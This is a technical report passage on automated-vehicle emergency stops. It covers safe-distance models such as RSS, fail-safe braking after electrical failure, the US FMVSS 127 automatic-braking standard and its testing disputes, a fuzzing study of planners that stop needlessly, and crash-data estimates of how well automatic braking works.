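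Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the three accelerations are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 metres before it brakes, by which time it has reached 26 m/s, and then needs another 84.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 metres. The required distance is therefore

$$12.75+84.5-39.1\approx 58\ \text{m}$$

or about 2.3 seconds of travel. Most of this distance comes from the assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear one. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² as well, 16 metres would be enough.

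Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error that an engineer at another company had found in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars in one lane do not collide if they obey the rule. The proof also applies to code compiled from the model. It cannot establish that cars move as the model assumes, so the project also built monitors that check this in simulated cars.

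### Whose duty it is to avoid the collision

RSS also assigns duties. The rear car must keep its distance, and the front car may brake. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules.

A single car cannot avoid every collision by itself, because others can still drive into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that avoiding every such situation is "neither meaningful nor possible". RSS is therefore designed to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* predicted that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human drivers. This prediction leaves out accidents for which someone else is responsible.

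In the two-car example from the previous section, the front car braked at 8 m/s², and a follower 37.5 metres behind hit it at 45 km/h. Under the values above, the follower should have been at least 58 metres away, so the front car had met its duty. Yet it could have prevented the crash by braking at 5 m/s², if it had enough room ahead.

Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page also says that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even if this means crossing a lane line. Mobileye's example is an object that suddenly appears ahead. If the same principle were applied to the traffic behind, the front car would have to brake more gently whenever it had room, but the distance formula does not account for this.

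### Passive safety

Robotics has another definition of safe motion, which does not depend on traffic law. A robot is passively safe if it is at rest whenever a collision happens. This modest requirement suits a slow robot with limited sensors, because the robot needs to predict the movements of things around it only until it has stopped. A warehouse robot that stops before a person walks into it has at least not added its own speed to the impact.

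A stronger version, often called passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to stop early and gently enough for others to avoid it. Proving this requires assumptions about how quickly the others react and how hard they can brake.

The difference is large on a road. In the two-car example, the front car comes to rest after 3.1 seconds, and the follower hits it about half a second later. The stop is passively safe because the front car is already stationary when it is hit, even though the collision happens at 45 km/h. The table applies four definitions to this stop. One is legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

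| Definition | What it requires of the front car | Does the hard stop satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal safety | To cause no collision while others obey traffic rules | Yes, if the law requires the follower to keep enough distance |
| RSS | To keep its own distances and respond properly to danger | Yes |
| Passive safety | To be at rest when a collision happens | Yes |
| Passive friendly safety | To leave others time and room to avoid it | No |

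Braking at 5 m/s² would satisfy all four if the road ahead were clear for 63 metres.

### Drivers who follow too closely

Pek and Althoff exclude vehicles behind the car in its own lane from their calculations, because traffic rules require those drivers to keep their distance. They include following vehicles only when the car changes lanes. If a collision happens anyway, they say, the manufacturer can prove that another road user broke the rules.

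Real followers often don't keep the distance that such a proof requires. With a human response time of 1.5 seconds, the RSS example requires a gap of 99 metres, or four seconds of travel. Brettin and colleagues ran simulations that started from gaps real drivers had left. At the same response time, more than a quarter of the scenes produced collisions, even with gentler braking at 3.41 m/s².

It still makes sense to leave following vehicles out of the proof, because a guarantee that depended on the driver behind would fail when it is needed. If a lorry is close behind and an object appears ahead, every available manoeuvre may end in a collision with one or the other. Software that checks plans would find none acceptable if it had to rule out both collisions, and any tailgating driver could put the car in this position.

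A planner could instead keep the guarantee for what is ahead and choose the gentlest stop that satisfies it. Pek and Althoff's planner penalises hard braking for the passengers' comfort. But it starts the fail-safe trajectory at the last possible moment, to avoid unnecessary interventions, and stopping later requires harder braking. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off, in which a more comfortable fail-safe manoeuvre makes the car more likely to have to switch to one.

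### Hidden road users

Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. A person behind a parked van is outside that field, so the planner has to account for people the sensors cannot detect. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* extends the planning cycle to account for hidden areas and limited sensor range.

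This can require very slow driving. Suppose a person might step out 8 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It can guarantee a stop only if

$$0.3v+\frac{v^2}{16}\le 8$$

which limits it to about 9.2 m/s, or 33 km/h. With 5 metres of room the limit is 25 km/h, and a street may have dozens of parked vans.

Researchers usually reduce this drawback by assuming limits on what hidden or visible people might do. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) plans around hidden road users with the same fallback rule. Its guarantee requires that the car start in a safe state and that the software never underestimate where others could go. In practice, it uses traffic rules to limit their possible movements, so a cyclist riding the wrong way out of a side street might fall outside the guarantee. Pek and Althoff's tests capped pedestrian speed at 2 m/s, which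 is slower than a running child.

Limited sensor range causes a similar problem on a motorway. With the values from the RSS example, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs 164 metres to stop for a stationary object. If the car first detects a dark shape at 100 metres, the guarantee does not hold, although full braking on dry asphalt would still stop the car in time.

False detections don't invalidate the proof. If the software classifies a shadow as an obstacle, the car carries out its verified stop, so a system with a valid proof can still stop needlessly several times a day.

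### Friction and time spent standing

A safe distance is only as reliable as the braking values used to calculate it. In the RSS example, if the front car is on dry asphalt but the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², the required distance rises from 58 to 143 metres. If both cars are on ice, it is only about 26 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. The danger therefore comes from a difference in grip between the two cars, which may become apparent only when the rear car brakes.

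In their driving tests, Pek and Althoff limited braking to 4 m/s², about half of what a good car can manage on dry asphalt. This leaves a reserve for a wet road but not for ice. They allowed sideways acceleration of up to 8 m/s², which leaves almost no reserve, though the highest value they measured was 4.8 m/s².

Part of the industry is trying to agree on such values, which would make proofs easier to compare. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, covers the assumptions that safety models make about other road users. According to the IEEE ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), a guide to applying the standard appeared in April 2025, and an amendment in May 2026 added more scenarios and kinds of road user. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, so the people whose behaviour the standard describes have no vote on it. Regulators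 occasionally attend as observers.

The proofs also treat a completed stop as safe indefinitely, so they set the risk of standing still to zero in the earlier sum of risks. Pek and Althoff give "standstill in dedicated areas" as an example of a safe state, but in one of their experiments the BMW swerved round a foam pedestrian into the left-hand lane and stopped there. This was harmless on a test site, but on a busy road the car's verified safe state would have been a standstill in a lane that other drivers use for overtaking.

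*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* accepts that a full stop is not always a safe state. In another paper, Pek and Althoff report that legislators regard the definition of safe states as an open problem that urgently needs solving. A planner can check whether a stop ends on the shoulder or in a lane, but someone first has to decide which places count as safe, and for how long.

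### Stopping after a total electrical failure

A car cannot follow a fail-safe trajectory if it loses the electronics that would carry it out, as could happen after a lightning strike or an attack with an electromagnetic pulse. Beyerer and colleagues designed a hydraulic brake for this case. A pressurised cylinder stores the energy for braking, and the working electronics keep it closed by sending a constant signal. When the signal stops, the pressure reaches the brakes through a preset valve.

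The planner has to keep adjusting the valve, because no fixed setting, including full braking, is always safe. Besides the risk of being hit from behind, full braking can cause a skid once the anti-lock system has lost power, or leave the car on a railway crossing. Gentle braking can carry the car past a safe stopping place into a junction.

In one simulation, a car was about to join a motorway at 60 km/h with another car close behind. Full braking would have risked a rear-end collision, while very gentle braking would have taken the car into the motorway traffic. The planner chose an intermediate setting. Once the car was on the motorway and its wheels were straight, it switched to gentle braking.

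Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues (2020), in *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, describe how the planner finds the best setting. It first builds a risk map $W(t,s)$, which gives a penalty for being at distance $s$ along the path at time $t$. It then looks for the deceleration $a$ with the lowest average penalty:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_0^{\Delta}\!\int_0^{H} W\big(t,\sigma(t,t_f,a)\big)\,dt\,dt_f$$

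The failure time $t_f$ can fall anywhere in the 0.25-second interval $\Delta$ before the next plan. The planner looks $H = 10$ seconds ahead, and $\sigma$ is how far the car has travelled along its path. The calculation assumes that a failure will occur within the interval, because the setting has no effect otherwise, so engineers don't have to estimate how likely a failure is.

The valve needs up to 0.08 seconds to move between its gentlest braking setting, 1 m/s², and its hardest, 9 m/s². If the electronics fail during this movement, the valve freezes partway. This could happen in up to 32% of failures, so the planner includes the intermediate settings in its average.

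Testing every deceleration against every failure time would take too long on a cheap computer, so Duerr and colleagues add up the penalties along the path once and store the running totals, giving more weight to places that more of the possible trajectories pass through. For any given deceleration, the car will be somewhere on a known stretch of the path at each moment, depending on when the failure happens. The planner finds the total penalty for that stretch by subtracting one stored total from another.

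The faster method took about 11% as long as a direct calculation and gave the same answers within numerical tolerance. Duerr and colleagues tested it on random risk maps and simulated traffic. They consider the set of scenarios too limited and call for tests with other vehicles, traffic and planning systems.

Minimising an average can still produce a bad result. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 20 metres from a railway crossing that is 15 metres wide. It cannot stop before the crossing even if it brakes at 9 m/s², and to get across, ignoring its own length, it must brake at less than 5.7 m/s². Braking at any rate between 5.7 and 9 m/s² stops it on the tracks. A valve moving from full braking to a setting below 5.7 m/s² passes through this range, and a failure at that moment would leave the car on the crossing.

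Beyerer and colleagues solve this with a second valve, which holds the brakes at a fixed setting while the first one moves and then switches over. The planner has to look further ahead to decide when to use the second valve, and this raised the computing time on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, from about 30 to 120 milliseconds. That still allows eight plans a second. The researchers also suggest penalising a stop on a crossing even when no train is in sight, to account for the hours the car might stand there, which the proofs leave out.

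Unlike fail-safe trajectory planning, this method accounts for following vehicles, but it does not provide the same guarantee. It finds the setting with the lowest expected penalty, and that setting can still lead to a crash.

The physical tests support the braking more strongly than the steering. Beyerer and colleagues switched off the anti-lock and stability systems for the 70 braking tests, as a real failure would. To steer, the design relies on a weak lock that holds the wheel at its current angle, but they had not built this lock. In 36 separate stops, a driver held the wheel straight by hand, and the car's sideways position after 90 metres varied with a standard deviation of just under 1 metre. Those stops began at no more than 80 km/h. A car braking gently at 3 m/s² from 108 km/h would need 150 metres to stop. Braking this gently on a motorway protects the driver behind, but it would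 give the car a longer distance in which to drift out of its lane.

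## Track, simulator and security tests of automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking is the most common kind of emergency stop that a machine starts by itself. Track tests show whether a real car brakes in time, without the assumptions about sensors, brakes and tyres that calculations and proofs have to make. They provide much less evidence about needless braking, and almost none about the risk of being hit from behind.

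### The US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the US legal standard for automatic emergency braking. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, publishes it as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. It applies to cars, light trucks and small buses of up to 4,536 kg. In the tests, testers use a dummy car and mannequins of an adult and a child.

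| What is ahead | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the driver also braking | Day |
| Car travelling at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the driver also braking | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking | Day |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Day, and dark in one version |
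| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the car's path | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The "driver" in these tests presses the brake pedal about one second after the collision warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². No test requires the car to avoid a collision from above 80 km/h without this braking. The system has to operate at up to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and 73 km/h for a pedestrian, but no track test goes above 100 km/h.

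The car passes only if it does not touch the target. Manufacturers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the standard, to accept five successes in seven runs. NHTSA refused in its reply to this and other petitions, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Testers can pick any speed within most of the speed ranges, so a manufacturer cannot tune the car for a few known speeds.

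The conditions are otherwise favourable. The track is dry, straight and nearly level, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, fog or low sun. The car carries a load of at most 277 kg. No bridges or signs are overhead, and any object that isn't part of the test must be at least 7.4 metres to either side of the car's path. These limits make results repeatable, but a car that passes could still perform badly on a wet road.

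None of these tests covers the motorway example at the start. The car in that example was travelling at 120 km/h, and the dark shape could have been a person lying down, whereas the test mannequins only stand or walk. The standard's definition of automatic emergency braking mentions "objects", but its tests require the car to stop only for vehicles and people, so a car could pass them all without being able to detect a lorry tyre.

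### Tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127 has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a 25 mm thick steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. In both cases, the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

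This limit applies to how hard the car brakes, and there is no limit on how long it brakes. Two seconds of needless braking at 2.4 m/s², which is below the limit, would slow the car from 80 to 63 km/h.

NHTSA chose the two scenes because it considers them the most common and because they are known to be difficult for existing systems, but it acknowledges that they are not comprehensive. In *NHTSA*, a report by the trucking news outlet Land Line, truckers blamed false activations on the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail along a curve. FMVSS 127 does not apply to heavy lorries, but a car with either fault could pass its tests, which take place on a straight track with nothing overhead.

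A few runs cannot establish a low error rate, even for a scene the standard includes. If a car drives over the plate ten times without braking, it could still, at 95% confidence, brake needlessly at up to one plate in four. On the road, a rate of one in a thousand could be a serious problem, and ruling that out with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without braking. NHTSA leaves the remaining cases to defect investigations and recalls, which depend on what happens after the cars are sold.

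### Nobody is driving behind the tested car

The standard does not specify a following vehicle, and NHTSA states that it does not dictate when or how hard a car brakes, as long as the car does not touch the target. Two cars can therefore get the same result even if they pose very different risks to the traffic behind.

Suppose two cars with automatic braking are each tested by approaching a stationary car at 80 km/h. The first brakes at 9 m/s² when it is 27 metres away, and the second brakes at 5 m/s² when it is 49 metres away. Both stop just in time and pass the test. If another car is following 1.5 seconds behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the first car at 46 km/h but stops about 8 metres short of the second.

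A manufacturer may even prefer the harder-braking car, because it can wait longer before braking, which gives the sensors more time to rule out a false alarm. The standard penalises a false alarm in two scenes and a late stop in every other scene, but it does not penalise a collision from behind.

In one of the standard's tests, the tested car follows another car that brakes at up to 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), and has to avoid hitting it. At 80 km/h with a gap of 12 metres, a system that brakes at 8 m/s² can wait 1.4 seconds before braking. If the car ahead made a full emergency stop at 8 m/s² instead, the system could wait only 0.54 seconds. The test therefore does not show that one car with automatic braking can safely follow another when the car ahead makes the kind of stop that the standard encourages.

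This weakens one of NHTSA's arguments. The agency expects false activations to cause little extra harm, partly because so many cars already have automatic braking. The system in a following car will usually react faster than its driver, which would reduce rear-end collisions. But the standard doesn't test how these systems respond to a car ahead braking at 8 m/s², and older cars and heavy lorries may not have a comparable system.

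Testers could put a programmed vehicle behind each tested car to find out which cars leave more room for a follower. They could not get the probability of a rear-end collision this way, because they would have to choose the following vehicle's gap and reaction time. Brettin and colleagues' simulations showed that the result depends heavily on the reaction time.

Measuring that reaction time requires human participants. In a driving simulator, researchers can make a car brake for something the driver behind cannot see, or leave it stopped in a live lane, without putting anyone at risk. They can also vary the hazard lights and the deceleration while keeping the rest of the run the same. Volunteers may be more alert than drivers on a familiar road, so the measured times could be too short.

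### The child behind the parked cars

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large car manufacturers, ran the main simulation in the dispute over FMVSS 127. It simulated, without human participants, the test in which a child steps out from behind parked cars. NHTSA reports that the Alliance found the car has to respond within 0.35 seconds in one version of the test. The Alliance argued that a driver behind could not react that fast and that a rear-end crash was likely.

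In the standard, the parked cars stand 2.2 metres to the side of the tested car's line of travel. A child walking at 5 km/h needs 1.6 seconds to cover that distance, so a car travelling at 50 km/h is 22 metres away when the child emerges. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the system has only about half a second to detect the child and decide to stop.

But a driver behind does not have to react within 0.35 seconds, because the gap gives extra time. With the same gap, reaction time and braking as the follower in the 80 km/h example, the driver would hit the stopped car at about 25 km/h. This would be much better than the front car hitting a child at 50 km/h. The Alliance's argument is stronger when there is no child, because then the braking causes the same rear-end collision without preventing anything.

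NHTSA replied that the simulation showed how such a crash could happen, but not that false activations would become more common. The criticism is fair, but NHTSA had no measured rate either. In its own analysis, it assumed the rate would stay the same as in existing cars, because it had too little data to estimate a change.

### Would a no-contact rule cause more false alarms?

Automatic braking is likely to produce more false alarms at higher speeds because it has to predict further ahead. To stop just in time for a stationary object, a car has to start braking when the time to collision is $v/2a$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its deceleration. At 8 m/s² this is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h, 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. When the speed doubles, the system has to predict twice as far ahead, and in that time a pedestrian may stop or a car ahead may turn off, making the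 braking unnecessary.

Toyota similarly argued in its petition that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen pointed out that pedestrians may change direction to avoid a collision. Neither company gave NHTSA data on how often this would lead to needless braking. The agency expects well-designed systems to avoid needless braking by updating their information as the car approaches, though waiting for better information uses up the distance available for braking.

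Both manufacturers proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. This would let the system brake only 0.04 seconds later from 40 km/h, because a car braking at 8 m/s² travels only about half a metre as it slows from 10 km/h to rest. In tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car that would barely have stopped in time from 40 km/h braked 0.15 seconds later, it would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h, well above the proposed limit.

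NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits from pedestrian braking. The estimate excludes the rear-end collisions that a more lenient rule might prevent, because nobody could say how many there would be.

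The Alliance also said that NHTSA should address false activations in the standard, comparing them to the injuries that early airbags caused. NHTSA answered that early airbags had to inflate with dangerous force to meet the standard of the time, whereas a car can meet FMVSS 127 without braking unnecessarily. That holds only if manufacturers can build sensors that miss very little and also raise very few false alarms, and two false-activation scenarios are too few to show whether they can.

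The standard could still do more good than harm even if the manufacturers are partly right. NHTSA estimates its benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra false activations would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded the rest. That supports requiring automatic braking in cars with drivers, but it is no reason to think that every additional stop by a driverless car is worthwhile, since the benefits come mainly from cases in which a driver failed to brake.

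### How well recent cars perform

Cars improved quickly in at least one track test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested cars approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. According to NHTSA, the share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. The other 44% hit it at least once, and a car travelling at 100 km/h needs twice the braking distance of one at 70 km/h.

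In NHTSA's 2023 tests, the best car hit the vehicle ahead in three of five runs in which that vehicle braked, at about 5 km/h or less, and avoided a collision in every other run. NHTSA concluded that the standard was achievable, because the car was not designed to meet it and cost less than the average new vehicle. The Alliance saw the results as evidence against a no-contact rule, because even the best car did not pass every run.

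The results show that some designs can achieve the required performance, but they are weaker evidence that a full range of models can do so reliably. A car that avoids a collision in 95% of runs would have only about a 60% chance of completing ten runs without contact, and manufacturers have to certify every model they sell.

Preliminary results from NHTSA's consumer rating programme indicate that 2025 models still have difficulty avoiding contact consistently in darkness and at high speed. The results are reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026. The release gives no failure rates and does not show whether the cars nearly stopped in time or hardly braked.

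NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had used the rapid improvement in the IIHS test to argue that manufacturers would be ready by 2029. Both statements could be true, because a system that stops for a car at 70 km/h may still fail to detect a pedestrian in the dark.

Comparable ratings have also been slow to appear. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reported in September 2025 that NHTSA had postponed its updated ratings, including those for pedestrian braking, until the 2027 model year. Manufacturers had complained that the agency had not published the procedures for the pedestrian tests.

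### The deadline in late 2026

FMVSS 127 is in force, but most manufacturers do not have to comply until 1 September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this date to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The deadline remains 2029 until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although NHTSA's headline uses the word "extends" and Land Line reported the new dates as settled.

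In its proposal, quoted by Land Line, NHTSA gave a commercial reason for the delay as well as a technical one. It said manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would then be prohibited from selling them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group found the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

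A court could still change the standard. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in spring 2026.

The proposal may eventually provide some of the missing evidence, because NHTSA asks for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Manufacturers are well placed to supply such data from cars already on the road, but they want the standard relaxed. Their figures will therefore be most useful if they include how far the cars drove and how the manufacturers decided that an activation was false.

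### Stops that other people can cause

The false-activation tests use scenes that happen to confuse a car. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined whether someone could confuse one deliberately. The team, led from the University of California, Irvine, tested three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. A planner is the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes.

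In the threat model, the attacker could not tamper with the car or its sensors and could only introduce ordinary things, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car. Blocking the road did not count as an attack, because a car should stop for an obstacle in its way.

Wan and colleagues needed a definition of a needless stop that was precise enough for a computer to check. They used driving norms to write down conditions under which the planner should continue, for example when the added objects leave the vehicle's lane free. Their testing program, PlanFuzz, started from 11,912 simulated scenes in eight kinds of driving situation and varied them, searching for decisions that broke these rules.

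PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws, with at least one in each planner. Eight could prevent the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. In simulations and tests with sensor recordings from real vehicles, the software could stop the car permanently on an empty road because of objects entirely off the road. In another case, a car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes.

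These numbers are counts of flaws, not of stops per kilometre. PlanFuzz searched for failures, so its results cannot show how often a car would meet one by chance. They also do not show that commercial robotaxis had the same flaws. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that stood still for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block the road. They suspected the planner because the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, but they could not confirm the cause.

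The study is also from 2022 and concerns planners made of hand-written rules. Software that learns to drive from data could have different weaknesses. Testers would still need to check it for needless stops, and they could use the same kind of rule to judge its decisions without knowing how it reached them.

### What an attacker changes

A low rate of needless stops is less reassuring when someone can choose when and where they happen. A planner might stop the car needlessly once in 100,000 km, nearly always on a quiet street. But a person who can reproduce the cause can trigger the stop repeatedly, in the places where it does the most harm. Every car running that version of the software may have the same flaw.

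Deliberately triggered stops are hard to prevent because the decision rule for braking can justify a hard stop even when the chance of a serious collision is small. Someone who wants to stop the car therefore only has to make it detect a possible person in the road. Raising the threshold for braking would make the car harder to disrupt but also more likely to hit someone.

Other drivers can exploit this caution without preparation. Wan and colleagues cite reports that Waymo cars had trouble leaving stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of them. These drivers may only have wanted to save a few seconds, but they had learned that the car would give way.

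Wan and colleagues mainly propose finding such flaws during development, and they released PlanFuzz to do so. PlanFuzz is better at searching for needless stops than a short list of track scenes, because a manufacturer cannot prepare for each scene in advance. But it can only find violations of rules that somebody has written, and a simulated scene may leave out whatever confuses a real sensor.

Remote assistance can help a stuck car, but it is not reliable. The Waymo car near the cones called for remote help twice, which made the situation worse, according to Wan and colleagues. A road crew eventually had to come. Remote assistance also becomes less effective if many cars need it at once, which an attacker could try to cause.

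Seven of the nine flaws caused permanent stops, so it would help if a car could recover from a mistaken stop by itself. It could reassess the scene from a slightly different position, or creep forward where it has enough room to stop again. This would shorten mistaken stops but would not prevent a collision during the initial braking.

Developers could prevent some needless stops by reducing the safety margins that make a planner treat a clear lane as blocked. A smaller margin leaves less room for a swerving cyclist or an error in the car's estimate of its position, so each reduction could replace a needless stop with a collision. Developers would have to repeat the collision tests after each reduction, including tests in which what the car detected as a roadside object is a person who steps into the road.

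## What crash and defect records show

Crash records include conditions that track tests leave out, such as wet roads, inattentive drivers and vehicles that follow too closely. They show that automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars prevents many collisions, and recent data give little sign that other vehicles hit equipped cars from behind more often. There is less evidence on needless stops, because a stop without a collision doesn't appear in crash records.

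### How many collisions automatic braking prevents

The best estimate is that cars with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 48–50%). It comes from *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment data for 98 million vehicles, and MITRE matched these with police reports from 16 US states.

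The study compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. It used the second number instead of mileage to represent the amount of driving, assuming that automatic braking does not change how often a car is hit from behind. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
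| Cars with automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, a 58% reduction. But equipped cars are newer, and new cars tend to crash less anyway. After PARTS adjusted for model year, driver age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and other factors, the reduction was 49%. The confidence interval is narrow because the sample is very large, but it mostly reflects random error, and the adjustment moved the estimate by much more than its width.

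The systems have improved, reducing front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that they also prevent a larger share of the more serious crashes, with a 55.3% reduction in those causing moderate or worse injuries, compared with 49.1% for all front-to-rear crashes. Both studies count a car as equipped even if its driver had switched the system off, so a system that is switched on may prevent more crashes than these figures show.

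The results also give some support to track tests, because models that failed the braking tests in NHTSA's consumer rating programme prevented fewer crashes on the road. Automatic braking was less effective in the dark and in conditions that the FMVSS 127 tests exclude, such as wet roads and curves.

The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists was much smaller. Cars with pedestrian braking had 9% fewer frontal crashes with them (95% confidence interval 3–14%). The reduction in the unadjusted counts was 26%, but most of it disappeared when PARTS adjusted for other differences. The strongest reason to stop for an unidentified object is that it might be a person, but the evidence that existing systems prevent collisions is weakest for people.

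### Whether other vehicles hit equipped cars more often

These estimates would be too high if automatic braking caused more collisions from behind, because the studies use those collisions to measure exposure. Let $s$ be the factor by which the system changes a car's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead, and $k$ the factor by which it changes the rate at which other vehicles hit the car from behind. The main PARTS study measures only the ratio of the two:

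$$\frac{s}{k}=0.51$$

If the system does not change how often vehicles are hit from behind ($k = 1$), it prevents 49% of collisions with the vehicle ahead. If it increases collisions from behind by 20% ($k = 1.2$), $s$ is 0.61 and it prevents only 39%. The pedestrian estimate is more sensitive to $k$. A 10% rise in collisions from behind would produce the whole estimated 9% reduction in pedestrian crashes, even if the system had prevented none.

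Early US crash data raised the concern that automatic braking could make other vehicles more likely to hit the braking car. Compared with cars that had neither a collision warning nor automatic braking, cars with the warning and full automatic braking were hit by other vehicles 20% more often. Cars with only the warning were hit 13% less often, and cars whose automatic braking worked only up to 19 mph (31 km/h) were hit 12% less often. Stronger braking at higher speeds might explain this pattern, but so might differences between the cars or their drivers.

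Later data point the other way. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) found that automatic braking was associated with "reduced or neutral" rates of being hit from behind per mile travelled. The study used mileage records for 8.6 million vehicles, collected at dealer visits or sent automatically by the cars. MITRE estimated each vehicle's mileage at the end of every year and linked it to police reports, which covered about 280,000 vehicles in crashes.

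The mileage study covers only one small SUV and one pickup model from each manufacturer, and it has no data on the drivers' age or sex. If buyers of the equipped cars drove more carefully, that could hide a small increase, though a general increase of 20% would be harder to hide.

*Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), an IIHS study of pickups, supports the main finding. It used quasi-induced exposure but also calculated crash rates per registered vehicle, which don't rely on collisions from behind. Automatic braking reduced pickups' rear-end crashes by 43%, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

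Automatic braking might not lead to more collisions from behind. A car that fails to brake and hits the vehicle ahead stops even more abruptly than one that brakes fully, so a close follower may hit it anyway. PARTS counts only two-vehicle crashes as collisions from behind, which makes automatic braking look slightly worse than it is. This definition includes a crash in which a car brakes just in time and is then hit by its follower, but leaves out the three-vehicle pile-up that might have happened without automatic braking.

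A moderate rise in collisions from behind would not cancel the benefit of automatic braking. Suppose that, without it, a group of cars would hit 100 vehicles ahead and other vehicles would hit 100 of them from behind. At the measured ratio of 0.51, automatic braking would reduce the collisions with vehicles ahead to 51. Collisions from behind would then have to rise by about half ($k \approx 1.49$) before the total exceeded 200. This comparison counts collisions without weighing their severity.

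But these figures are averages over everything the systems do. If most activations are for a real vehicle ahead, the driver behind can often see why the car is braking. Needless activations could each be much more dangerous but too rare to change the average much. Separating the two kinds of activation would require records of what the system detected and whether anything was there.

PARTS could in principle collect such records, but every decision needs the agreement of all participants, including the carmakers, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. Each carmaker gets only combined, anonymous results to compare with its own cars. Tesla, whose cars prompted the largest number of complaints described below, is not among the nine manufacturers in the study.

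### Robotaxis and the traffic behind them

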